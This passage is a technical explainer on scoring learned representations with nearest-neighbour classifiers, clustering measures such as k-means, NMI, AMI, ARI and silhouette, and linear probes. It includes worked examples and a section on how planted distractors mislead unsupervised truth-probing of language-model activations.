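With two classes, let η be the probability that an input at point x belongs to class 1, and assume that η changes smoothly with x. With unlimited data, the nearest labelled point is so close to x that its probability of being in class 1 is also η. The two labels are then like independent tosses of the same biased coin, and they differ with probability 2η(1 − η). The best classifier always guesses the likelier class, so its error r at x is the smaller of η and 1 − η. The nearest neighbour's error is therefore 2r(1 − r), which is at most 2r.

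If η is 0.9 everywhere, the Bayes error is 10% and the nearest neighbour's error is 18%. A majority vote among k neighbours lowers the error to 12.2% at k = 3 and 10.7% at k = 5. If k keeps growing with the size of the bank, but its share of the bank shrinks to zero, the error converges to the Bayes error.

The bound also works in reverse. If the nearest neighbour's error on a representation is 18% with unlimited data, no classifier, linear or otherwise, can get below 10% error on those vectors. But real banks are finite, and the measured error may be well above what it would be with unlimited data, so a bad kNN score does not prove that the classes overlap.

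### What learned features change

The usual theory of how quickly kNN approaches its limit treats raw inputs, such as pixels. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, extended it to vectors produced by an encoder. For two classes, n labelled points and d features, they proved that the expected error exceeds the Bayes error of the raw inputs by at most, up to constant factors,

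1/√k + L(k/n)^(1/d) + E^(1/4)

The term 1/√k is the noise from using only k labels. In the middle term, (k/n)^(1/d) reflects how far away the k nearest points are. L is the maximum rate at which g can change, where g is a chosen function that predicts the class probability from the vector. E is the average squared difference between g's prediction and the true probability given the raw input. It is large if the encoder has discarded information about the class. For example, an encoder that replaces x with |x| maps −1 and +1 to the same point, so no amount of labelled data can separate them.

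The exponent 1/d is why more data can help so slowly. Halving the middle term takes 2ᵈ times as many labelled points, which is 1,024 times as many for d = 10 and about 10³⁰ times for d = 100. In practice, vectors tend to lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the representation has features. Doimo puts this intrinsic dimension between 10 and 100 for typical layers, even those with around 100,000 activations.

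The raw inputs would score better on the bound if labels were unlimited, because an encoder can only lose information. The better geometry of the encoder's vectors usually outweighs this loss when the number of labels is realistic. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020), a companion paper that runs the single-nearest-neighbour classifier on pre-trained vectors, describes this as a trade-off between faster convergence and bias.

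Choosing g to be a logistic regression with weights w links nearest neighbours to linear probes. L is then at most a quarter of the length of w, and E measures how well the probe's probabilities match the true ones. So if two encoders have equally accurate probes, the one whose probe has smaller weights should do better with nearest neighbours. A probe with large weights changes its prediction over a short distance, so a point's neighbours are more likely to lie on the other side of the boundary. The comparison is only valid if the two encoders' vectors have a similar overall scale, because rescaling all the features together changes the weights but not the neighbours.

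Rimanic and colleagues tested this on 30 feature transformations, from simple dimension reduction to pre-trained networks, across three image and three text datasets. For each, they compared the nearest-neighbour error with the number of features, the probe's squared error on test data, and the size of the probe's weights.

The number of features was a poor predictor of the nearest neighbour's error, and on the text datasets the two were sometimes negatively correlated. Wu and colleagues similarly found that kNN accuracy on ImageNet rose from 34.0% with 32 features to 41.0% with 128, then fell to 40.1% with 256. On images, the probe's squared error tracked the nearest neighbour's error closely, and adding the size of the weights helped little. On text, the squared error alone was misleading for some of the best transformations. Adding the size of the weights improved the fit, with a correlation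 of 0.917 on SST2, a set of film-review sentences.

Adding a second variable to a fit cannot lower its correlation on the same data, so the higher correlation alone is modest evidence. Among good transformations with similar squared errors, those with smaller weights had lower nearest-neighbour errors, as the theory predicts, and this is stronger evidence.

kNN and linear probes can rank the same models differently. In a comparison of ResNet-50 models in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the self-supervised method OBoW scored 0.6 points higher than Barlow Twins, another self-supervised method, on the linear probe (73.8% against 73.2%) but 4.1 points lower on kNN (61.9% against 66.0%).

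### Hubs

In high dimensions, some points are among the nearest neighbours of many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call these points hubs in *Hubs in Space*. For each point, they counted how many other points had it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, because every point has k nearest neighbours, but the counts can be very uneven.

They drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and measured the skewness of the counts at k = 5, using Euclidean distance. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few values far exceed the rest. The counts had a skewness of 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. Across 50 real datasets, the rank correlation between the number of dimensions and skewness was 0.62. Real data had weaker hubs than random data with the same number of dimensions, which fits their finding that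 hubs depend on the intrinsic dimension.

Hubs arise because points near the mean of the data are, on average, slightly closer to the other points. A point's average squared distance to the data equals its squared distance from the mean plus the data's total variance. The difference hardly matters in 3 dimensions, where distances vary a lot, but in 100 dimensions all distances are nearly equal, and being slightly closer is enough to make a point one of the nearest neighbours of thousands of others.

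Doimo found an extreme case in ResNet152, an image network with 152 layers. At layer 34, where the intrinsic dimension is highest, the ten most common images appeared in almost half of the 90,000 neighbourhoods. This must be an average, since the most common image appeared in 75,663. Without hubs, an image would appear in about 30. The hub images were mostly simple, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background.

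Those ten images take up about a sixth of all the neighbour places at that layer. They belong to at most ten of the 300 classes, so almost all of those places count as mismatches, and agreement could not be much higher than 0.83 even if every other neighbour had the right label. The measured agreement at that layer is far lower, and agreement rises sharply only near the output.

In a kNN classifier, a hub's label affects many predictions, so one mislabelled hub can cause many errors. Radovanović and colleagues use the term antihubs for points that appear in few or no neighbourhoods, so their labels rarely affect a prediction. Changing the distance does not reliably prevent hubs. Cosine distance produced none on normally distributed random points, but it did on uniformly distributed ones. Reducing the number of dimensions may not be an easy remedy either.

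### Why researchers use it

The main attraction of kNN is that it has little to tune. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* reports that linear-probe and fine-tuning results varied a lot with settings such as the learning rate. The paper also uses kNN because it needs only one pass over the data, no altered copies of the images and no tuning except of k. The protein study similarly used kNN to test the vectors without further supervised training.

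A kNN score can also show that a result is an artefact of how a probe is fitted. Arputharaj and colleagues used kNN to confirm such an artefact in their least-squares probe scores. The probe's accuracy correlated with the condition number of a model's vectors (the ratio of their largest to smallest spread along any direction), but the correlation vanished when they used kNN instead.

Nearest neighbours are also easy to inspect, since anyone can look at the images behind a wrong prediction. In the worst cases Wu and colleagues show, none of the ten nearest images has the right label, but they look much like the test image. Both kNN formulas score such neighbours the same as unrelated images.

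## How clustering scores a representation

A clustering algorithm, unlike a kNN classifier, groups points without using labels, so a representation scores well only if the groups that stand out in its space match the labelled classes.

### K-means

The usual algorithm is k-means. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that make the following total as small as possible:

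J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here μ(i) is the centre nearest to point xᵢ. The steps are:

1. Choose k starting centres. A common method, k-means++, picks one data point at random, then picks each further centre from the data with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre chosen so far.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.
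4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can raise J, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. For example, suppose k = 2 and four points lie at the corners of a wide rectangle, (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1). If the centres start at (2, 0) and (2, 1), the two bottom points form one cluster and the two top points form the other. Each centre is already at the mean of its points, so nothing moves, and J is 16. Grouping the two left points together and the two right points together gives a J of 1. The usual remedy is to run k-means from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest J.

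K-means also depends on the scale of the features. Dividing the first coordinate of the four points by ten gives the top-and-bottom grouping a J of 0.16 and leaves the left-and-right grouping at 1, so the best grouping changes. An unpenalised linear probe would give both versions of the features the same score. K-means tends to find compact, roughly round clusters, so it may split a long, thin class into pieces.

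### Comparing clusters with classes

Suppose k-means with k = 3 divides 12 images, four of each animal, like this:

| | Cats | Dogs | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so an external clustering score must not depend on how the clusters are numbered. Matched accuracy is the share of points labelled correctly under the best one-to-one pairing of clusters with classes. Here the best pairing is cluster 1 with cats, 2 with dogs and 3 with horses, which gets 10 of 12 points right, or 83%. When there are many clusters, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one.

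With K classes and K clusters, matched accuracy uses the best pairing of clusters with classes, so it cannot fall below the average over all pairings, which is exactly 1/K. Random clusters usually score higher than 1/K for the same reason. Matched accuracy also penalises extra clusters. If the cats had split into two clusters of two, one of those clusters would count as wrong although it contained only cats.

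Normalised mutual information (NMI) needs no pairing. It starts from entropy, H, the average number of bits needed to state a label. For three equally common classes, that is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing the cluster saves:

MI = Σ (nᵢⱼ/N) log₂(N nᵢⱼ / (aᵢ bⱼ))

where nᵢⱼ is the number of points in cluster i and class j, aᵢ is the size of the cluster, bⱼ is the size of the class, and the sum covers the cells that are not empty. In the example, knowing that an image is in cluster 1 settles its class. In clusters 2 and 3, the three-to-one split leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Averaged over the 12 images, 0.541 bits remain, so the mutual information is 1.585 − 0.541 = 1.044. NMI divides this by the mean of the class entropy and the cluster entropy. Both are 1.585 here, so NMI is 0.66.

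A serious flaw of NMI is that it can rise just because there are more clusters. If each of the 12 images gets its own cluster, knowing the cluster identifies the image and therefore its class, so the mutual information is the full 1.585 bits. The entropy of the clusters is 3.585 bits, and its mean with the class entropy is 2.585 bits, so NMI is 1.585/2.585 = 0.61. This is almost as high as before, although the algorithm has grouped nothing.

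Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects this by subtracting E, the average mutual information that would result from shuffling the labels while keeping the sizes of the clusters and classes fixed:

AMI = (MI − E) / (mean of the two entropies − E)

In the example, each cell of a shuffled table is the number of images from one class, such as the four cats, in a random draw of four images from the 12. Summing the expected contribution of all nine cells gives E = 0.337 bits. AMI is then (1.044 − 0.337)/(1.585 − 0.337) = 0.57. For the single-image clusters, every shuffle gives the same mutual information, 1.585 bits, so AMI is 0. Shuffled labels score 0 on average, and a perfect match scores 1. The correction matters most when there are few points per cluster.

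The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of points instead. The 12 images form 66 pairs, of which 18 share a class, 18 share a cluster and 12 share both. By chance, 18 × 18/66 = 4.9 pairs would share both. The index is the excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

ARI = (12 − 4.9) / (18 − 4.9) = 0.54

(When the class and cluster counts differ, their mean takes the place of the 18 in the denominator.)

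The same clustering scores 0.83, 0.66, 0.57 or 0.54, depending on the measure. The gap can be much wider on real data. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) report an average AMI of 64% and an average ARI of 23% for one model's vectors on ImageNet. They preferred AMI because it works better when class sizes are unequal, as in about half of their datasets, but they found the same trends across models with ARI.

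### The silhouette

The silhouette is an internal score. For a single point, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the point's average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score for a clustering is the average of s over all points. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters, near 0 for overlapping ones, and negative when points are closer to another cluster than to their own. The Davies-Bouldin index is a similar score, computed from cluster centres, in which lower is better.

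For example, three clusters on a line might be {0, 2, 4}, {10, 12} and {30, 32}. The point at 4 is at distances 4 and 2 from the other points in its cluster, so a is their mean, 3. Its average distance is 7 to the second cluster and 27 to the third, so b is the smaller, 7, and s = (7 − 3)/7 = 0.57. If the algorithm had put this point with 10 and 12 instead, a and b would swap and s would be −0.57.

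Silhouettes shrink towards 0 in high dimensions, where all distances are similar. With the 100 irrelevant features of the earlier cat-and-dog example, the typical distance is about √200 = 14.1 within a class and √204 = 14.3 between classes, so the silhouette of the true classes is about 0.01. A linear probe could still separate them perfectly. Xu, Lowe and Trappenberg (2024) similarly found, in *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress*, that the silhouette of the true CIFAR classes in a 512-dimensional space stayed within 0.05 of zero, even as linear-probe accuracy changed during training.

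### Choices that move the score

Agglomerative clustering, unlike k-means, does not need a preset number of clusters. It starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, stopping when it reaches a chosen number of clusters or when the two closest are farther apart than a set threshold.

Lowe and colleagues clustered with the number of clusters fixed at the true number of classes, and also with the number set by a threshold tuned on ImageNet training images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the threshold produced 204 clusters of vectors from a ViT-B trained with DINO. AMI was 56%, compared with 75% when the number was fixed at ten. But on iNaturalist photographs of 10,000 species, the threshold produced 614 clusters and an AMI of 20%, while 10,000 clusters gave 15%. Fewer clusters probably scored higher there because the vectors separate broad groups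 of organisms better than individual species.

The comparison covered five algorithms: k-means, agglomerative clustering, spectral clustering (which groups points using a graph of nearest neighbours), affinity propagation (which picks representative points and groups the others around them) and HDBSCAN (which finds dense regions). Agglomerative clustering, given the true number of clusters, scored best by a small margin, and HDBSCAN scored worst.

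HDBSCAN's rank depends on how the researcher treats the points it leaves out as noise, which were often half of a dataset. On the DINO ViT-B's ImageNet vectors, it assigned 74% of the images to clusters. AMI was 77% on those images alone, but 56% when the noise counted as one extra cluster. K-means, which has to place every image, scored 67%. Leaving out the noise would have made HDBSCAN the best algorithm, but only because it would have been scored on the easier images.

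Researchers often reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. UMAP, a non-linear method, connects each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph, then places the points in a smaller space so that neighbours stay close. For most trained encoders, Lowe and colleagues got the best results with UMAP, and any number of dimensions from 5 to 200 worked about equally well. The exception was spectral clustering, because it already includes its own reduction step. For raw pixels and untrained networks, PCA was usually better. The researchers conclude that training places images on a curved, low-dimensional surface within the larger space, which a linear method like PCA cannot unfold.

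UMAP does not preserve distances, so clustering after UMAP depends heavily on which points are neighbours, as a kNN score does, and can give a different result from k-means on the original vectors. Two papers that both report "k-means AMI" may have measured different geometric properties if only one applied UMAP first.

Clustering can also take more computation than people expect. A typical k-means run on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 9 hours on two processor cores. For 100,000 images, agglomerative clustering needed up to 72 GB of memory, compared with 6 GB for k-means, because its memory use grows with the square of the number of points. The whole project took 7.6 years of computing time, most of it spent choosing settings.

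### Encoders on 26 datasets

Lowe and colleagues used these methods to test whether encoders trained only on ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class ImageNet set, would produce meaningful clusters on other images. They compared networks trained on ImageNet's labels to four kinds of self-supervised network: MoCo-v3, DINO and VICReg, which learn by matching different views of the same image, and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The architectures were ResNet-50 and ViT-B, although not every method was available for both. Lowe and colleagues left out DINOv2, a stronger model, because its much broader training data overlap with the usual test datasets.

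They clustered 26 datasets, divided into five groups by type, without adjusting any settings to them, and averaged AMI over six clustering methods (the five algorithms, with agglomerative clustering run both ways). The table gives the results in percentage points of AMI and omits MAE. "Fine-tuning" here means further training on ImageNet's labels, after which they clustered the new vectors.

| Datasets | Self-supervised minus supervised | Change in self-supervised after fine-tuning |
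|---|---|---|
| In domain (such as ImageNet and CIFAR) | −9.8 | +11.1 |
| Same classes in another style (such as sketches and art) | −7.5 | +8.1 |
| Similar images with new classes (such as scenes) | −10.7 | +11.0 |
| Fine-grained classes (such as birds and aircraft) | No significant difference | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Far from ImageNet (such as microscopy, satellite images and digits) | +4.1 | −5.8 |

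Training on ImageNet's labels improved the clusters for images like ImageNet's and made them worse for very different ones. Fine-tuned self-supervised networks beat purely supervised ones by 1.2 points on the similar images but fell 1.3 points below them on the very different ones. This is probably because training with labels teaches a network to discard differences that do not help distinguish ImageNet's classes, and some of those differences matter for tumour tissue or satellite images.

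MAE behaved differently. Its vectors clustered badly on ImageNet, with an average AMI of 23%, but fine-tuning raised this to 78% and improved its clustering on every group of datasets.

The p-value for distant data (below 0.0001) makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 40 comparisons behind it are not independent. They come from only eight datasets, each used with five encoders. The group averages also hide large differences between datasets. In the fine-grained group, the DINO ViT-B scored 88% and the supervised ViT-B 67% on Oxford Flowers, but they scored 13% and 24% on Stanford Cars.

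Raw pixels scored 54% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the trained encoders scored 56% to 82%. A fairly high AMI on such simple images is therefore weak evidence of what the encoder learned. The paper describes the scores of raw pixels and untrained networks as negligible on every dataset, which is true of ImageNet, where raw pixels scored 2%, but not of MNIST.

Scores also fell as the labels became finer. iNaturalist labels each photograph at seven levels, from kingdom down to species. At each level, Lowe and colleagues measured the share of the information in the labels that the clusters explain, using a version of AMI that divides by the class entropy alone. This share was high for kingdom, phylum and class but at most 10% for species.

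### Judging clusters without labels

The silhouette would be more useful than AMI if it could identify good encoders on unlabelled data. In an earlier study of ten datasets, *Zero-shot Clustering of Embeddings with Self-Supervised Learnt Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2023) found a correlation between silhouette and AMI of 0.65 for ResNet-50 encoders and 0.70 for ViT-B encoders. The larger study of 26 datasets also found a strong rank correlation, which was higher when the silhouette was computed in the UMAP-reduced space than in the original one.

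Xu and colleagues had reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three self-supervised methods and saved a copy every 20 epochs (passes over the training data). For each copy, they compared clustering scores with linear-probe accuracy. AMI correlated strongly with probe accuracy, at 0.88 to 0.98 over whole training runs. The silhouette's correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.59, and all were negative when the untrained starting network was excluded. With MoCo-v2 on CIFAR-10, for example, the correlation was −0.78, so the silhouette tended to fall as probe accuracy rose.

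Xu and colleagues computed silhouettes in the original 512 dimensions, followed single networks through training and used probe accuracy as the standard. Lowe and colleagues compared finished networks, used AMI as the standard and got their best results after UMAP. Both groups agree that the silhouette is uninformative for untrained networks. Lowe and colleagues add that it may also mislead in the middle of training, before the vectors settle onto a curved surface.

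Their positive result is limited because they computed the correlation across all the datasets together. Some datasets are easy for almost any trained encoder and produce both tight clusters and a high AMI, which raises the correlation even if the silhouette does not show which of two encoders is better on one dataset. Xu and colleagues also found that the result depended on which encoders they compared. Across five sizes of supervised ResNet, the silhouette's correlation with probe accuracy was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100, but across three families of architecture together it was −0.06 and 0.13. Lowe and colleagues recommend first checking the silhouette against AMI on a small labelled sample.

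Other label-free signals can fail in a similar way. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) describes a self-supervised network trained on generated images whose underlying factors were known. During part of training, a ridge probe recovered these factors less and less accurately, while the falling training loss and rising effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions the vectors actually use) suggested progress.

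### Several valid groupings

The central weakness of clustering is that it finds the most prominent grouping, which may not match the labels. In SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the label is the digit in the centre of the image. None of the encoders that Lowe and colleagues tested scored above 12% AMI on SVHN, averaged over the clustering methods, yet the clusters were compact, with silhouettes about as high as on other datasets. Lowe and colleagues found that the clusters grouped images by the colour and font of the digits rather than by which digit was shown.

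Datasets with more than one set of labels can be used to measure this. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of objects, labelled both by object (goldfish, volcano) and by art form (graffiti, origami). Clusters from a supervised ResNet-50 had an AMI of 34% with the object labels and 19% with the art-form labels. For a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, the figures were 18% and 24%. The DINO clusters carried more information about art form, although the network would look much worse if judged by the object labels alone.

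The choice of labels can also inflate an encoder's score. BreakHis, a set of microscope images of breast tumours, contributes to the self-supervised advantage on distant data. Its 32 classes combine eight tumour types with four levels of magnification. The DINO ResNet-50 had an AMI of 43% with the combined classes, against 26% for the supervised network. DINO's AMI was 35% with magnification alone, 22% with tumour type and 14% with whether the tumour was malignant. So much of its high score came from detecting magnification, although its score on malignancy was still twice the supervised network's.

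Backgrounds can have a similar effect. Lowe and colleagues tested this with images from ImageNet-9, whose makers cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The AMI of clusters from the supervised ResNet-50 fell from 71% with backgrounds from images of the same class to 60% with random backgrounds. For VICReg, it fell from 58% to 40%. Self-supervised training gives each image its own vector, which also reflects the background, so the background can easily affect which cluster an image joins.

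*No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) used Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated scenes of 3D objects that can be grouped correctly by shape, texture, colour or number of objects. Each of these four labellings has ten categories. The labellings are almost statistically independent, so knowing a scene's colour barely helps to predict its shape. According to Lowe and colleagues, the paper found that k-means on self-supervised vectors tends to group the scenes by shape.

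No single clustering could do well on all four labellings. Ten clusters carry at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, and a perfect match with any one labelling uses all of it. Since the labellings are nearly independent, the four NMI scores can add up to at most about 1. A linear probe avoids this limit because the researcher trains a separate one for each labelling, so all four could be perfect. A low AMI on one labelling is therefore weak evidence that the representation lacks that information.

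In more recent work, the task is to find multiple groupings of the same data. *CoTeMIC* (2026) uses text to guide the clustering and evaluates this method on seven datasets, including a version of Clevr-4, that each group their images by several criteria.

### Planted distractors in language models

Whether clustering finds the intended concept matters for language models as well as for images. Some researchers hope to use a language model's activations to tell, without labels, whether a statement is true, because people may not know the right answers themselves. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested this on film reviews, where the correct answer was whether the review was positive or negative.

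They made two texts from each review, one ending in "positive" and one in "negative", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then normalised the two sets of activations separately, so that the last word would not be the most obvious difference. Three unsupervised methods had to sort the reviews into two groups:

- K-means with two clusters.
- PCA, which split the reviews at zero along the direction in which the differences between paired activations varied most.
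- Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to give the two texts confident probabilities that add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should.

A logistic regression trained with labels served as the ceiling, and a probe with random weights as the floor. Since the unsupervised clusters have no labels, the researchers assigned the two labels in whichever way gave more than 50% accuracy. For two clusters, this is the same as matched accuracy, and chance is 50%.

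On the original reviews, all three methods did well. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of all three methods at sorting reviews by sentiment fell to about 50%. K-means and PCA sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS did so in many runs but not others, depending only on its random starting weights. The logistic regression, which was trained on labels, worked well in all the experiments, so sentiment could still be read linearly from activations that clustering divided by an irrelevant word.

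A more realistic distractor had the same effect. When each prompt included a randomly positive or negative opinion from a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the methods may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the last word of the text, so the result does not prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

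The results were less uniform in another experiment with a subtler distractor. Alice answered sample questions about the topics of texts, but she always answered wrongly when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS runs then gave her wrong answers for companies, while k-means and PCA mostly stayed accurate. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce the CCS failure on three other models. Prompt wording also mattered. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret questions literally raised accuracy on Chinchilla, especially for k-means and PCA.

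Laurito and colleagues also used clustering to remove distractors. They averaged the two activations of each pair, which cancels most of the difference between the true and false versions, and clustered these averages. They then normalised each cluster separately before running the unsupervised methods. For Mistral-7B on film reviews with random words added, this raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and of PCA from 0.51 to 0.81. The ceiling, set by a method trained on labels, was 0.94.

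This repair works only if the distractor forms clusters of its own. Later tests used less artificial distractors. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compared CCS, PCA and several prompting methods, though not k-means, on solutions to school maths problems. Some solutions came with a distracting feature unrelated to correctness. Accuracy for most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a solution. It changed by less than 5 points when the distractor was extra punctuation, and by less than 2 when it was verb tense. The researchers suggest that the model represents a character's agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense. Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by leaning even when the prompt asked for factual accuracy.

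The opposite problem is a label that is not prominent at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method in which a language model labels a dataset so that the labels are consistent and predictable from one another. In one test, the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way of guessing this preference, and the method did no better than chance.

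Prominence depends partly on how the network happens to store information. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which introduced CCS, notes that a direction in the activations can be stretched or shrunk without changing the network's behaviour, provided that later layers adjust. Stretching can change which direction has the most variance, and it can also change the clusters, as it did for the corners of the rectangle. Two networks that behave identically could therefore get different clustering scores.

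## Why the three measures can disagree about the same vectors

A linear probe, a kNN classifier and k-means can give very different scores to the same vectors, and two features are enough to show how.

### Two long bands

Suppose the first feature is +1 for every point in class A and −1 for every point in class B, while the second is spread evenly from −10 to 10 in both classes. On a plot, the classes form two parallel lines, 20 units long and 2 units apart.

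A linear probe needs only the sign of the first feature, so it classifies every point correctly.

The single nearest neighbour does well only if there are enough labels. A labelled point of the other class is always at least 2 units away. With 100 labelled points per class, the nearest point of the right class is 0.1 away on average, and fewer than one test point in a million gets the wrong label. With 5 per class, that average distance is 1.9, and many test points are closer to the other line. For a test point in the middle of its line, the chance that none of the 5 points of its own class lies within r is (1 − r/10)⁵. The chance of an error is therefore

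∫ ½(1 − t/10)⁴ (1 − √(4 + t²)/10)⁵ dt

where t is the distance, measured along the line, to the nearest point of the other class. This comes to 22%. Test points at the ends of a line have neighbours on only one side, and their error rate is 37%. The average over the whole line is about 24%.

K-means with two clusters fails however many points there are, because it chooses the split that removes the most variance. Here the lines have half-length a = 10 and the classes sit at ±δ, with δ = 1. The irrelevant feature has variance a²/3 = 33.3. Cutting both lines in the middle reduces this to a²/12 = 8.3, which removes a²/4 = 25 per point, while separating the classes removes only δ² = 1. K-means therefore cuts across the lines, and each cluster contains half of each class, for a matched accuracy of 50% and an NMI of 0. It finds the classes only if δ is greater than a/2 = 5.

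*K-Means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* proves that if cluster membership could take any value instead of being all or nothing, the principal components would be the best solution. K-means therefore tends to split the data along directions of high variance, but not always the direction of highest variance. At δ = 5.5, the irrelevant feature still has the larger variance (33.3 against 30.3), so the first principal component points along the lines. But separating the classes removes more variance than splitting the irrelevant feature (30.3 against 25), so k-means finds the classes.

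Something similar can happen in real networks. Doimo found that the density peaks in iGPT, an image generator trained without labels, did not match the ImageNet classes, but close neighbours in its middle layers shared a class.

### What standardising fixes

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation leaves the classes at ±1 and shrinks the lines to the range −1.73 to 1.73. Separating the classes now removes 1 unit of variance per point, while cutting across the lines removes only 0.75, so k-means finds the classes. Standardising also lowers the nearest-neighbour error with 5 labels per class from 24% to less than 0.2%.

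The same argument works for any number of uncorrelated features. After standardising, the variance is 1 in every direction, and a split into two clusters can remove at most the variance along the line joining their centres. Splitting by class removes all of that variance. Another feature can tie with the class only if it also takes two equally common values. The random "Banana" or "Shed" that Farquhar and colleagues added to their prompts was a distractor of this type, so standardising alone would not make the class stand out from it.

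Standardising can also make distances less informative about class. Suppose two classes sit at ±10 on one feature, and 50 other features are noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The class feature contributes 400 to the squared distance between two points from different classes, and the noise contributes about 1. After standardising, the class feature contributes 4 and the noise about 100. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) accordingly advises sometimes leaving a feature that varies little with little influence.

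The underlying problem is that a feature's spread does not show whether it is relevant. *Recovering the number of clusters in data sets with noise features* (2016) notes that k-means treats all features as equally relevant. De Amorim and Makarenkov (2020), in *Improving cluster recovery with feature rescaling factors*, instead weighted features by their relevance within each cluster. In their tests on real and synthetic data, this recovered clusters better than ordinary normalisation.

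### Adding irrelevant features

Nearest-neighbour accuracy on the unstandardised lines falls as we add irrelevant features that each run from −10 to 10. For k = 1, this accuracy is the same as neighbour label agreement. With 100 labels per class, it is almost 100% with one irrelevant feature, about 97% with two, about 73% with three and only a little above 50% with ten. Each new feature makes the space 20 times larger, so the labelled points are much farther apart, while the gap between the classes stays at 2.

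The classes remain perfectly separable by a flat boundary throughout, although a probe trained on few labels may not find it.

### A chessboard of four blobs

The probe can also be the measure that fails. Suppose four equally large blobs of points, each with radius 1, are centred at the corners of a square, (5, 5), (−5, 5), (−5, −5) and (5, −5). Blobs at opposite corners share a label and blobs at adjacent corners have different labels, as on a chessboard.

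With a few labelled points in each blob, the nearest labelled neighbour always gives the right label, because points in the same blob are at most 2 apart and points in different blobs are at least 8 apart.

No straight line can classify more than 75% of the points correctly. For any four points, one from each blob, the segment joining the two class A points crosses the segment joining the two class B points. If a line separated the two pairs, the segments would lie on opposite sides of it and could not cross. Any line therefore misclassifies at least one of the four points. A line that cuts off a single corner blob reaches exactly 75%.

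K-means with two clusters groups neighbouring corners, such as the two on the left and the two on the right, because this reduces within-cluster variance by 25 units per point. Grouping opposite corners would not reduce it, since both pairs are centred on the middle of the square. Each k-means cluster is therefore half A and half B, so matched accuracy is 50%.

With four clusters, k-means finds the blobs, and giving each cluster its majority label classifies every point correctly. But matched accuracy stays at 50%, because it pairs each class with only one cluster, while NMI is 1 bit divided by the mean of 1 and 2 bits, or 0.67. This type of problem led Dyballa and colleagues to measure neighbour label agreement as well as NMI, because the number of unseen classes might not match the number of groups present.

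### When clustering guarantees linear separability

If k-means with one cluster per class recovers the classes perfectly, a linear classifier can also separate them perfectly.

The proof uses an expansion that Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, applied to a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class mean. K-means puts x in the cluster whose centre c is nearest, which is the one with the smallest

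‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖²

The term ‖x‖² in the squared distance is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest 2c·x − ‖c‖². This is a linear score with weights 2c and bias −‖c‖², the same form a linear probe uses. If each cluster contains one whole class and nothing else, naming each cluster after its class gives a linear classifier that makes no errors.

The proof also applies to imperfect clusterings. If k-means reaches 80% matched accuracy with one cluster per class, some linear classifier gets at least 80% of the same points right. A trained probe may still score lower, because it minimises a different loss and is tested on new points.

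The result holds only if there is one cluster per class and the clustering is done in the original space or a linear transformation of it, such as a standardised or PCA-reduced version. Four clusters, each labelled by its majority class, recover the chessboard perfectly, although no line can separate its classes. UMAP is not linear, so a good clustering score after UMAP, as in many of Lowe and colleagues' results, does not guarantee that a linear probe will do well on the original vectors.

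The converse is false. The two long bands are linearly separable, but k-means scores 50%.

A representation can cluster well by class but give poor nearest-neighbour accuracy. With 1,000 standardised irrelevant features and unlimited unlabelled points, the best two-cluster solution still separates the classes, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with 100 labelled points per class would be right only slightly more than half the time.

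### Changes that leave each score the same

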